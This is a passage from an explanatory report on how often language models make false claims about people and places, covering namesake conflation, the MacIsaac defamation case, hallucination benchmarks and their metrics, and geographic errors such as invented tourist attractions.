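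An abstention can also contain false claims. Asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, the model Mistral 7B generated an answer that called it not widely known, then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand and found false information about related things in 11 of them. The hallucination rate counts all 11 as successes, so it understates how often a reader would form a false belief.

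PhantomBench leaves out personal names, so its percentages do not measure how often models invent facts about people. A test of invented people would also be harder to build, because almost any plausible first name and surname may belong to somebody. But the results are relevant to little-known people, because models treated invented things much as they treated rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of name, the correlation between abstention rates for invented things and for real things with at most 15 matches in Dolma was 0.78, compared with 0.31 for invented and common things. Many job applicants appear as rarely in the training text as these rare things, but the study did not test whether models also treat little-known people much as they treat invented ones.

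Web search helps with invented names. Jung and Gonen noticed that the commercial versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which search the web before answering, often correctly declined to answer, probably because the search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare things that do exist, since it may return a few matches and the model may still make up the missing details. Some organisations also cannot let a model search the web, for privacy or security reasons.

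### When several people share a name

A search for a shared name is more likely to return too much information than too little. The results may describe several people, and the model has to work out which statements are about the same person.

Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, trace the difficulty with shared names to how models learn. A payroll database keeps two employees called Maria Santos separate by attaching a staff number to every entry. A language model learns from text, which has no such identifiers, so it can separate the two women only by the words that appear near their name.

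When people share a name, a model can combine true facts about each of them into a biography that fits none of them. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, give the example of Dick Hanley, a name that Wikipedia lists for both a swimmer and an American football figure. A Llama 2 model wrote a single biography that gave Hanley the swimmer's year of birth, 1936, and the football figure's year of death, 1970. A reader would conclude that the swimmer had died in his thirties.

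To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee compiled AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that Wikipedia lists as ambiguous. On average, 4.6 Wikipedia entities share each name. For each name, they retrieved the five most relevant Wikipedia passages and told a model to write a biography using only those passages, with citations. The passages had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)" that could have helped the model tell the people apart.

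The usual way to score such a biography is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits the text into short claims and checks each one separately:

FActScore = (number of claims that the knowledge source supports) / (number of claims)

When claims are checked against all of Wikipedia, a claim passes if it is true of any Dick Hanley. The swimmer's birth and the other man's death both pass, so the biography scores 100%. Checking citations has the same weakness, because each sentence can cite a page that supports it even when the pages are about different men.

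Chiang and Lee's corrected version, D-FActScore, adds two steps before the check. It first groups the claims according to how many people a reader without outside knowledge would think the text describes. It then links each group to the one Wikipedia entity that fits it best, and checks the group's claims only against that entity's page. Let *A* be the set of all claims, *Aᵢ* the group that seems to describe the *i*-th person, and *Cᵢ* the page linked to that group. Then

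D-FActScore = (1/|*A*|) × Σ*ᵢ* (number of claims in *Aᵢ* that *Cᵢ* supports)

The new score penalises a model for merging people but not for mentioning more than one. Suppose a biography treats two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer and a football figure, as one person. Of its ten claims, seven are true only of the swimmer and three only of the football figure. All ten form a single group, which is checked against the swimmer's page because that page fits best. The three claims about the football figure now fail, so the score is 70% instead of 100%. If the text had made clear that it was describing two men, the claims would form two groups, each checked against the right page, and the score would stay at 100%.

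Chiang and Lee hired annotators to score 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B fell from 94.8% on FActScore to 78.4% on D-FActScore, Tulu 2 13B from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore because it copied more faithfully from the passages, but lower on D-FActScore because it was worse at distinguishing people who shared a name. Its texts drew on an average of 1.7 people while appearing to describe only one. ChatGPT's texts drew on 2.3 people and appeared to describe 2.2, so they usually made it clear that the name was ambiguous.

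When Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names automatically, Llama 2 70B did hardly any better than the 13B version, at 86.4% against 86.0%. Automatic scoring was more lenient than the annotators, but it ranked the three models in the same order. When a model wrote about only one of several people in the passages, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in only 45–55% of cases. An employer who supplied only a name could not assume that the model would pick the best-known person with that name, let alone the applicant.

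D-FActScore still gives every claim the same weight. A biography with nineteen correct claims about an applicant and one conviction that belongs to a namesake would score 95%. The score is useful for comparing models, but it does not measure how much damage a particular mix-up between two people would do.

The models in this experiment date from 2023, and more recent evidence suggests that newer ones can tell namesakes apart when they have enough context. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski had GPT-5.1 list facts about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the things those facts mentioned, and so on until they had a database of 1.6 million entities. Each time a name came up, GPT-5-mini used the statement containing it and short descriptions of possible matches to decide whether the name referred to an existing entry. For example, if a statement listed "Munich" as a notable work of the actor Mathieu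 Amalric, the description of the existing "Munich" as a German city showed that the work needed its own entry.

The finished database has separate entries for 131,990 entities that share 41,275 names. The researchers checked 100 cases in which the system had added a mention to an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were correct. They also checked 100 pairs of entries with the same name, and every pair referred to two different things.

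These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well a model would do with an applicant's name. Most repeated mentions of a name in the database refer to the same thing, so a random sample of 100 includes few difficult cases. GPT-5-mini also had a description of each possible match to compare. A recruiter who types only a name provides no such description, so the model has to rely on whatever the search returns for context.

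Chiang and Lee consider the case of someone without a Wikipedia page, such as a doctoral student. A search might find a LinkedIn profile and a list of academic papers under the same name. To establish that both belong to one person, a system could check whether the profile links to the list, or whether both link to the same personal website. Without such links, the shared name is not enough to show that they belong to the same person.

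### The MacIsaac case

The dispute between the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac and Google shows how damaging it can be when a system that searches the web merges two people. It concerns an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages and places above the search results. *Alleged defamation* (2026), a Canadian Press report on rdnewsNOW, describes the statement of claim that MacIsaac filed in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026. According to the claim, the overview included statements that MacIsaac had been convicted of sexual assault, internet luring involving a child and assault causing bodily harm, and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac asked for $1.5 million in damages.

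MacIsaac has said in interviews that the overview drew on articles about another man. If so, the search found real articles, but the system attributed their contents to the wrong person. A filter that only compared each sentence with the articles would have missed the error, though comparing first names would have caught it if the two men shared only a surname.

The reports of the case include no detailed account from Google. In December 2025, its Canadian branch said that it frequently changes its AI summaries and that, when they misinterpret online content, it uses the mistakes to improve the system. The Lethbridge Herald (2025) reported MacIsaac as saying that Google had apologised, but the later statement of claim says that it did not.

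MacIsaac has withdrawn his lawsuit against Google. Global News reported the withdrawal on 19 August in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026), and Powless (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, dates the notice of discontinuance to 29 July. The case therefore leaves no ruling on whether Google is liable for the overview and no finding on how the error arose, so the evidence for conflation remains MacIsaac's own account.

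## How do evaluations measure false claims about people, and how do current models score?

MacIsaac's lawsuit concerned one summary about one man, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. To measure that, researchers need many questions and a way to mark the answers. Some tests use short questions with a single correct answer. Others check each claim in a biography the model writes, or replay real conversations and check the model's new replies for factual errors.

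### Short questions about people

PersonQA is OpenAI's in-house test of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. OpenAI published results for three of its models in April 2025, in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on how it tested those models before release. The results attracted attention because o3, though newer and more capable than o1, gave wrong answers about twice as often (33% against 16%). The smaller o4-mini answered wrongly 48% of the time.

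Three measures help to interpret such figures. Suppose a model faces *N* questions, answers *C* of them correctly and gets *W* wrong. On the rest it abstains or gives an incomplete answer. Then

accuracy = *C* / *N*

conditional hallucination rate = *W* / (*N* − *C*)

net score = 100 × (*C* − *W*) / *N*

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The conditional hallucination rate measures how often the model made a false claim when it did not answer correctly. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

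The table shows these measures for PersonQA. OpenAI published the first two columns, and the others are calculated from them, assuming both are shares of all the questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Conditional hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% | 31 |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% | 26 |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% | −12 |

Each measure ranks the three models differently. The o3 model has the highest accuracy, but its conditional hallucination rate is the worst because it hardly ever abstained. Its net score is just below that of o1, which answered fewer questions correctly but abstained far more often. According to OpenAI, o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones.

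OpenAI's more recent system cards use a different hallucination test, which covers only conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. It is the only hallucination test in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, and two October cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of them gives a PersonQA score, so readers can't use them to check whether these models make fewer false claims about people than o3 did.

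### Short questions about general knowledge

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, covers many subjects, including people. OpenAI kept a question only if at least one of four answers from its own models was wrong, so the set is deliberately hard. It estimated that about 3% of the reference answers were faulty. These faults matter much more when a model gets only a few questions wrong than when it gets half of them wrong.

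Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google cleaned up the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), which keeps 1,000 of the questions. They removed near-duplicates, dealt with questions whose sources disagreed, evened out the mix of topics and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. Their main score is F1, which combines accuracy with the share of attempted answers that are correct:

F1 = 2*C* / (*N* + *C* + *W*)

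F1 penalises guessing less than the net score does. A guess raises the net score, on average, only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. It raises F1 whenever that chance is more than half the model's current F1, so a model with an F1 of 70% can raise it, on average, with any guess that has more than a 35% chance of being right. On the PersonQA figures, o3 would have a higher F1 than o1, at 61% against 58%, although o1 has the higher net score.

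Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from April 2026, answered 70.2% correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests. These scores don't separate wrong answers from abstentions. In the *Nature* experiment by Kalai and colleagues, however, Gemini 3 Pro almost never abstained on the original SimpleQA, which suggests that it answered most of the remaining SimpleQA Verified questions incorrectly.

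Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a Google set of questions in 12 languages, drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. The model answered 12.1% of the questions wrongly, the lowest share of any model compared, and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It answered about a third correctly, and its conditional hallucination rate was about 18%. An employer who asks in English about an applicant known only from Korean or Hungarian sources is asking a similar kind of question, and these results suggest the model would most likely say it does not know.

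### AA-Omniscience and the current leaders

The most recent scores come from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and science, engineering and mathematics. At its launch in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 gave more correct answers than wrong ones, and their net scores were only slightly above zero.

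Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which followed in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. Even so, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, both the highest of any model. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so

wrong answers = 79 − 67 = 12%

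neither correct nor wrong = 100 − 79 − 12 = 9%

conditional hallucination rate = 12 / (12 + 9) = 12/21 ≈ 57%

Artificial Analysis rounds its published scores to whole numbers, so the true conditional rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. The 9% includes partial answers as well as abstentions, because v1.1 counts both in the denominator.

When Fable 5.2 fails to produce the right answer, it makes a false claim 57% of the time. This conditional rate leaves out the questions it answers correctly. Someone reading its answers needs the share of definite answers that are wrong, which is 12 out of 91, or about 13%.

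Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both have a conditional rate of 4%, the lowest on the test. Whatever their accuracy, they can therefore give wrong answers to at most about 4 or 5 questions in 100, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2. They must also know less than Fable 5.2, or at least answer fewer questions. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, at different effort settings, so neither Gemini model can score above 64. With a conditional rate of 4%, their accuracy can then be at most about two-thirds.

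The choice between the two depends on how much harm a false answer does. Suppose that a cautious model has an accuracy of 60% and a conditional rate of 4%, so that it gets 1.6% of questions wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable 5.2 scores higher, by 67 points to about 58. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the cautious model scores higher, by about 55 to 43. They tie when a wrong answer does roughly 1.8 times as much harm. A student looking up a formula might accept Fable 5.2's higher rate of wrong answers, but a false statement that an applicant has a criminal conviction does far more harm than an answer of "I don't know".

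Ranking models by the conditional rate alone is no better, because a program that always replied "I don't know" would have a perfect rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the test, 8%, probably because it declines most questions. By contrast, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5, an earlier version of Fable, came first on both net score and accuracy but 15th on avoiding hallucination.

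A model's error rate can also change with its effort setting. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis measured a conditional rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, nearly three times its rate at medium effort. In November it measured 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, close to the figure for Fable 5.2. A company that tests a model at one setting and uses it at another may therefore get a different error rate.

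How readily a model guesses can change quickly from one generation to the next. In November 2025 Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest conditional rate, at just over a quarter, and Artificial Analysis reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's was more than three times as high. Within a year Google's models went from among the most willing to guess to the least. The question set changed, so an exact comparison is impossible, but that change is unlikely to account for a drop of this size. The drop fits the argument of Kalai and colleagues that guessing depends heavily on what developers reward.

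Artificial Analysis published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private. Models do not appear to score well because they saw the public questions in training. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1, net scores on the public questions were on average within 0.2 points of those on the private ones, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991.

None of the six domains is specifically about people, and models' rankings vary by domain. In the first round, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The model that leads overall may therefore not lead on questions about people.

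### Checking biographies claim by claim

Employers and banks are more likely to ask for a summary of a person than for a single fact, and a summary may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) splits a biography into short claims and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. In the first experiment, human checkers found support for 42% of the claims by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 58% of those by ChatGPT and 71% of those by PerplexityAI, which searched the web before answering.

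Scores depended heavily on how well known the person was. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in typical training text to 16% for those mentioned least. All three systems are long obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models, but the theory of rare facts predicts this kind of decline.

FActScore measures only precision, the share of a model's claims that are true, so a model that writes one true sentence about a person scores 100%. FActScore also counts claims as correct if they are true of someone else with the same name. Chiang and Lee's D-FActScore corrects this flaw.

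Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled the problem of short answers in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Their LongFact set has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, and each prompt asks for a long, detailed answer about a concept or about a particular thing, such as a person or an event. If an answer contains *S* supported claims and *N* unsupported ones, and a reader would want *K* facts, then

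precision: *P* = *S* / (*S* + *N*)

recall: *R* = *S* / *K*, or 1 if *S* is greater than *K*

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With *K* set at 64, one of the values that Wei and colleagues used, an answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores only 0.27. An answer with 60 true claims and six false ones scores 0.92, although the six false claims would usually matter more to an employer than the length of the answer. This scoring makes sense for a question about the Second World War, but it is a poor standard for a little-known person about whom only five facts are public. A model that gave all five correctly and then stopped would score 0.14, and it could improve on that only by finding facts that are not public or by adding true but trivial sentences.

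Wei and colleagues also automated the checking. In their system, SAFE, a language model splits an answer into claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, searches Google and decides whether the results support it. On about 16,000 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators 72% of the time. The researchers then examined 100 disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. These results are usually read as a success for automatic checking, but they also show how often paid human checkers made mistakes with such claims.

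*WildHallucinations* (2024), by Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, is the test closest to the subject of hiring and finance. It uses 7,919 names of people, places, companies and other things, taken from real conversations between users and chatbots, so the set reflects what people ask about. About half had no Wikipedia page. Each of fifteen models described all 7,919, and an automatic system checked the claims against pages collected from the web.

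Models made more errors about people and finance than about geography, and more about things without a Wikipedia page. Most job applicants and small businesses belong to the groups with higher error rates. The gap between people and geography may arise partly because facts about places tend to be stable and widely repeated, whereas facts about people change and often appear on few pages. The method may also widen the gap, since a true claim about a little-known person can fail the check if none of the collected pages mentions it. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and it would need repeating with current ones before anyone could rely on the size of these differences.

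### Replaying real conversations

Benchmark writers choose questions because they are difficult or because they are easy to grade, but users ask questions for other reasons. OpenAI therefore now measures factual errors mainly on ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI used prompts representative of real conversations and had a language model with web access check the responses for factual errors.

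The most detailed recent version is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. It uses three sets of prompts:

- Factuality-heavy prompts represent the conversations in which facts matter most, and form the main set.
- User-flagged prompts come from conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model.
- High-stakes prompts are difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

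A model grader with web access finds the false claims. OpenAI then reports the share of individual claims that are false (the claim-level error rate) and the share of responses with at least one false claim (the response-level error rate). GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default, on all three prompt sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's rates were more than 60% lower on high-stakes prompts and about 30% lower on the other two sets.

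The improvement on high-stakes prompts is encouraging for finance, but it doesn't establish how often GPT-5.6 would make a false claim about a loan applicant. The set mixes financial questions with medical and legal ones, and a financial question, such as how to tax a pension, may require no knowledge of any particular person.

Claim-level and response-level rates can move very differently. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.5 made more claims per response. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. If each claim has a probability *p* of being false, independently of the others, then a response with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

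1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If a model makes 20 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, 64% of responses contain an error. If the chance of error falls to 4% but the model now makes 25 claims, the figure is still 64%. These figures are approximate because real errors tend to cluster, but they show how a developer can truthfully report a big improvement that a user hardly notices. For someone whose application depends on one summary, the response-level rate usually matters more than the claim-level rate, because a single false claim may be enough to get the application rejected.

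Later cards focus on the user-flagged conversations and record whether a new model makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. In July 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the clearest gains at the fastest, lowest-effort settings. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), a news report, states that GPT-6 Sol makes about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on these conversations.

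This test probably overstates new models' progress, because OpenAI selected conversations in which earlier models had made errors. A new model that was no more accurate overall but made different mistakes would still repeat fewer of the old ones. The slight drop in overall errors and much clearer drop in repeated errors in July are roughly what such selection would produce. Selection cannot easily explain the large drop in all errors for GPT-6 Astra, which is better evidence of real progress.

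The prompt sets are also designed to produce very high error rates, and OpenAI warns that these rates do not show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in ordinary use. Multiplying the improvements from one system card to the next would be unreliable, because the comparisons use different model versions and effort settings.

OpenAI also uses a method that is closer to ordinary use. It samples past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write a new final reply, and uses another model to label problems in that reply, including "fabricated facts". OpenAI describes the rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.6 Sol as very low but adds that the labelling model is less precise for this category than for others. The method had flagged fabricated facts more often for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flagged cases were false alarms caused by the removal of identifying details.

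Tests on anonymised conversations protect users' privacy, but a grader has little chance of checking what the model said about a person whose name and employer have been removed. These tests are therefore likely to be weakest on claims about private individuals.

### How much search helps

Published figures for models with and without search are often hard to compare because the questions also differ. For example, OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports that the model's reasoning version answered 40% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly without web access. With web access, 4.8% of its responses to prompts typical of ChatGPT contained a major factual error. Search accounts for part of that difference, but SimpleQA is also much harder than the average conversation.

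Google DeepMind's FACTS benchmark suite, from December 2025, has separate sections for closed-book questions and questions that a model answers with a search tool. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the closed-book section and 83.8% on the search section. The two sections use different questions, so the gap of about seven points can't be attributed to search alone. OpenAI says that the grader for the August 2026 results could search the web, but doesn't say whether the tested models could.

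*WildHallucinations* offers a cleaner comparison because it tested the same base models on the same names, with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval reduced errors only slightly. Search tools have improved a great deal since 2024, and current models may well gain more from them. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that search solves the problem for people with little information about them online.

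### What the tests miss

Most of the people in these tests are public figures, because test writers need facts they can look up. An answer key about private individuals would be hard to compile without invading their privacy, and publishing it would make the invasion worse. Most job and loan applicants, however, are private individuals. PhantomBench needs no answer key, but it leaves out personal names.

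Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader mislabels one claim in twenty, whether the claim is true or false. If 4% of a model's claims are false, the grader will mark 8.6% as false, and most of those will be true. If a new model halves the real rate to 2%, the reported rate will fall only to 6.8%, so a 50% reduction will look like a reduction of about 21%. When checking claims about people, a model grader with web access may also find a page about a namesake or repeat an error from the web.

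All these tests give every error the same weight, so a wrong graduation year counts as much as an invented fraud conviction. A model could improve its score by getting more dates right while making just as many damaging accusations. A test for use in hiring or banking would need to report serious false claims separately, and because these are rare, it would need many thousands of examples to measure them well. If a model falsely accused one person in 2,000 of a crime, a test with 500 people would most likely include no such cases.

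People can check what a model claims about them because they already know the answers. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, built a benchmark called MonperrusBench that checks models' answers against the facts of his own life. Results for one person cannot provide an error rate for the population, and a professor has a larger presence on the web than most people do. But the same approach would work with a few hundred volunteers from ordinary occupations, who could each mark a model's answers about their own education and career.

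## How reliable are models about places?

Researchers can check claims about places more easily than claims about private individuals, because maps, business directories and census tables record what exists and where. The results suggest that models answer questions about locations more accurately than questions about many other kinds of fact, at least for well-documented subjects. *FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) linked statements in Wikidata, a public database of facts, to supporting passages in Wikipedia. The researchers then asked two models closed-book questions about a sample of 2,000 facts, 500 of each of four types.

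On English facts, GPT-4o gave wrong answers to 12.8% of geographic questions, 16.5% of questions about quantities, 31.7% of those about relationships between people and organisations, and 34.2% of those about dates. It declined to answer fewer than 3% of questions of each type. The geographic figure probably comes from fewer than 200 questions, which is enough to show that GPT-4o did better on geography than on dates, but not that it did better on geography than on quantities.

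GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the ranking of the four types is more informative today than the percentages. The sample also favours well-documented facts, because it draws only on Wikidata. Elsewhere in the paper, Shen and colleagues count birthplaces and places of death as geographic facts, so some of these questions may be about people. Models do much worse on tests that use street maps and county statistics.

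### Places that do not exist

A model would need nearly complete information about an area to avoid recommending an invented attraction. Training text almost never lists what a village lacks. Guidebook writers, for example, had no reason to mention that Weldborough, in Tasmania, has no hot springs. A model could treat the lack of any mention as a sign that an attraction doesn't exist, but most small real attractions are also missing from most of the text about their region.

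Saueurs reports that the tour company's AI-generated article listed the nonexistent Weldborough springs alongside the real Hastings Caves and Thermal Springs in the south of the island. For *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, Ralphs (2026) spoke to Kristy Probert, who owns the Weldborough Hotel. Probert received the first enquiries in September 2025. Soon she was getting about five phone calls a day, and at least two or three people a day came to the hotel looking for the springs. The nearby Weld River is so cold that prospectors searching it for sapphires and tin wear wetsuits. The tour company's owner said that he normally reviewed each post, but that the contractor's article went online while he was abroad.

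The second incident took place in Peru. According to Saueurs, who relays a BBC report, two tourists had paid about €140 to reach a remote rural road in the Andes and were looking for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". A local guide overheard them and stopped them from going further. The evidence is only the guide's account to the BBC, so it is weaker than for Weldborough, where both the hotel owner and the tour company confirmed the error. Both inventions used the name of a real place, though. Humantay is a mountain with a well-known lake and Weldborough is a village, so a tourist who looked up either name would have found genuine photographs and directions.

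Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell real places from invented ones. They built multiple-choice questions from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and from the company Foursquare's directory of places. One question asks whether the Haidian Library, the invented Silver Spoon Cafe, or neither is a point of interest in Beijing.

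On questions about whether places in Beijing exist, the best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 48%, compared with 41% for random guessing. GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Many of the errors were omissions, in which a model rejected a real place by choosing "none of the other options". Wang and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from missing knowledge rather than a tendency to invent. But a multiple-choice test cannot measure how often a model would invent a café unprompted. PhantomBench comes closer to measuring this, and several models tested on it readily gave locations for things that do not exist.

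### Wrong addresses, coordinates and opening hours

A model may correctly state that a place exists but still get its details wrong. An address or a set of coordinates has to be exactly right, and a model can infer little of it from the surrounding text. Changing the first decimal digit of a latitude by one moves the point about 11 kilometres. Opening hours are even harder to get right, because they change with the season and web pages often give them without a date.

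Wang and colleagues also asked about the attributes of real places, such as a shop's address and category or the length of a road. The best scores in Beijing were 54%, against 27% for guessing, so models beat chance by more on these questions than on questions about whether a place exists. The researchers set the wrong numerical options far from the true value, so a model could answer correctly by knowing only that a road is closer to two kilometres long than to ten. The test doesn't cover opening hours, so it doesn't measure how often models make the mistake that left two travellers stranded on a Japanese mountain after the ropeway had closed.

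### Impossible routes

To plan a route, a model needs to know which roads meet, how far apart places are and what lies between them. Two villages three kilometres apart on a map can be forty kilometres apart by road if a gorge separates them. A map shows this, but an article about either village is more likely to cover its history, population and climate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found this gap in Wikipedia, which describes places but largely leaves out their neighbours. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from previous studies that models also fail to generalise the idea of a neighbourhood, so learning which places are next to each other in one area does not reliably help them elsewhere.

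The Beijing test included questions about relations, such as whether two roads intersect or which places are close together. The best model scored 49% on these questions, compared with 39% for guessing. A route combines many such facts, and one error can make it impossible to follow.

Anne Hardy, an adjunct professor of tourism at Southern Cross University in Australia, told CNN that she had seen many AI suggestions for day walks that were wrong about the length, difficulty or weather, and that 90% of AI-generated itineraries contain mistakes. The 90% figure is weak evidence because Ralphs does not name the research behind it or explain what counted as a mistake, which might include anything from a misspelled café name to a missing bridge. Hardy's concern about safety is easier to accept, since some of Tasmania's remote walks have no services or phone coverage.

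### Wrong statistics

Many facts about a country or district are numbers in official tables. The population of France appears in many documents, but the share of a rural county's residents who have lived in the same home for five years may appear in a single table cell. Like a stranger's birthday, that share also follows no rule that would let a model work it out from other facts, such as the figure for the next county.

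*WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024), the best-known early test of models' factual accuracy about places, tested 20 models on 11 World Bank statistics for each country, including population and carbon dioxide emissions. Error rates were 1.5 times higher for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America. Models sometimes cited the World Bank for a false figure, which makes readers less likely to suspect an error.

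*LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tests models on American counties rather than countries. Its 14,782 questions cover 526 counties and draw on official statistics, local news and Reddit. The statistical questions draw on 34 indicators for each of 180 counties, divided equally among urban, suburban and rural areas. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the official figure.

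Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 12.8% of its numerical answers correct. It answered every question, so it gave a wrong number about 87% of the time. GPT-4o answered only about 40% of these questions. Most of the later models answered at least 90%, but answering more questions improved their accuracy little. GPT-4.1, for example, answered every question and got 6.2% right, the same as GPT-4o.

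The 2% limit is strict. If a county's median household income is $60,000, an answer of $61,500 counts as wrong, and so might a figure that was correct a year or two earlier. Some of the 87% of answers marked wrong are therefore near misses that wouldn't matter to a tourist. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, at 52.5%, on questions about local events and customs, where a model graded each answer by its meaning. Newer models may know more, but there is still little text about these places for them to learn from.

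### Why accuracy differs between regions

Other tests have also found regional gaps in accuracy. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) tested models on 600 fact-checked statements, spread evenly across six regions. Every model judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. *TiEBe* (2025), a set of more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, found that models' accuracy correlated with national wealth, human development and years of schooling.

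The usual explanation is that people have written less about poorer places. *Richer Output for Richer Countries* (2024) examined this by counting how often each country's name appears in the Pile, a large public collection of training text. Models generated more distinctive travel recommendations and stories about countries that appeared more often. Distinctiveness had a moderate to high correlation with these counts for every model, but only a weak to moderate correlation with income per person. This supports the explanation, although distinctive recommendations are not necessarily accurate.

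Models' accuracy about a place seems to depend more on how often their training text repeats a particular fact than on the total amount of text about the region. The best model got seven out of eight statistics about American counties wrong, even though there is probably more English text about the United States than about any other country. An American county's statistics can be as rare in training text as those of a district in Malawi.

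*ListQA* (2026), which tests whether models can recall complete lists of facts, appears to contradict the simple version too. Models did worst on Africa and Asia, as expected, but South America was among the regions where they did best. The South American result may be a quirk of the sample, because 78% of the questions concern North America, leaving few for each other continent.

Wang and colleagues extended the street-map test from Beijing, London and New York to Cairo, Kabul, and Sucre in Bolivia, which have less written about them. They report that models have less knowledge of these three cities. But GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored about the same overall for Kabul and Sucre as for London. The table shows its scores for two kinds of question separately, with the score for random guessing in brackets.

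| City | Does the place exist? | How are places related? |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 58% (41%) | 48% (39%) |
| London | 48% (43%) | 48% (37%) |
| Beijing | 45% (41%) | 45% (39%) |
| Cairo | 49% (44%) | 39% (40%) |
| Kabul | 56% (42%) | 40% (39%) |
| Sucre | 55% (39%) | 40% (38%) |

GPT-4o-mini recognised real places in Kabul and Sucre better than in London, but on how places relate to one another it beat guessing by only three percentage points in Sucre and one in Kabul. The other six models tested on all six cities did not beat guessing on relations in either city, and none of the seven did in Cairo. In London, the best of the seven beat guessing by 11 points. One possible reason for the high recognition scores in Kabul and Sucre is that the map data for these cities list mainly prominent places, which are easier to recognise. If so, the scores overstate what models know about the two cities.

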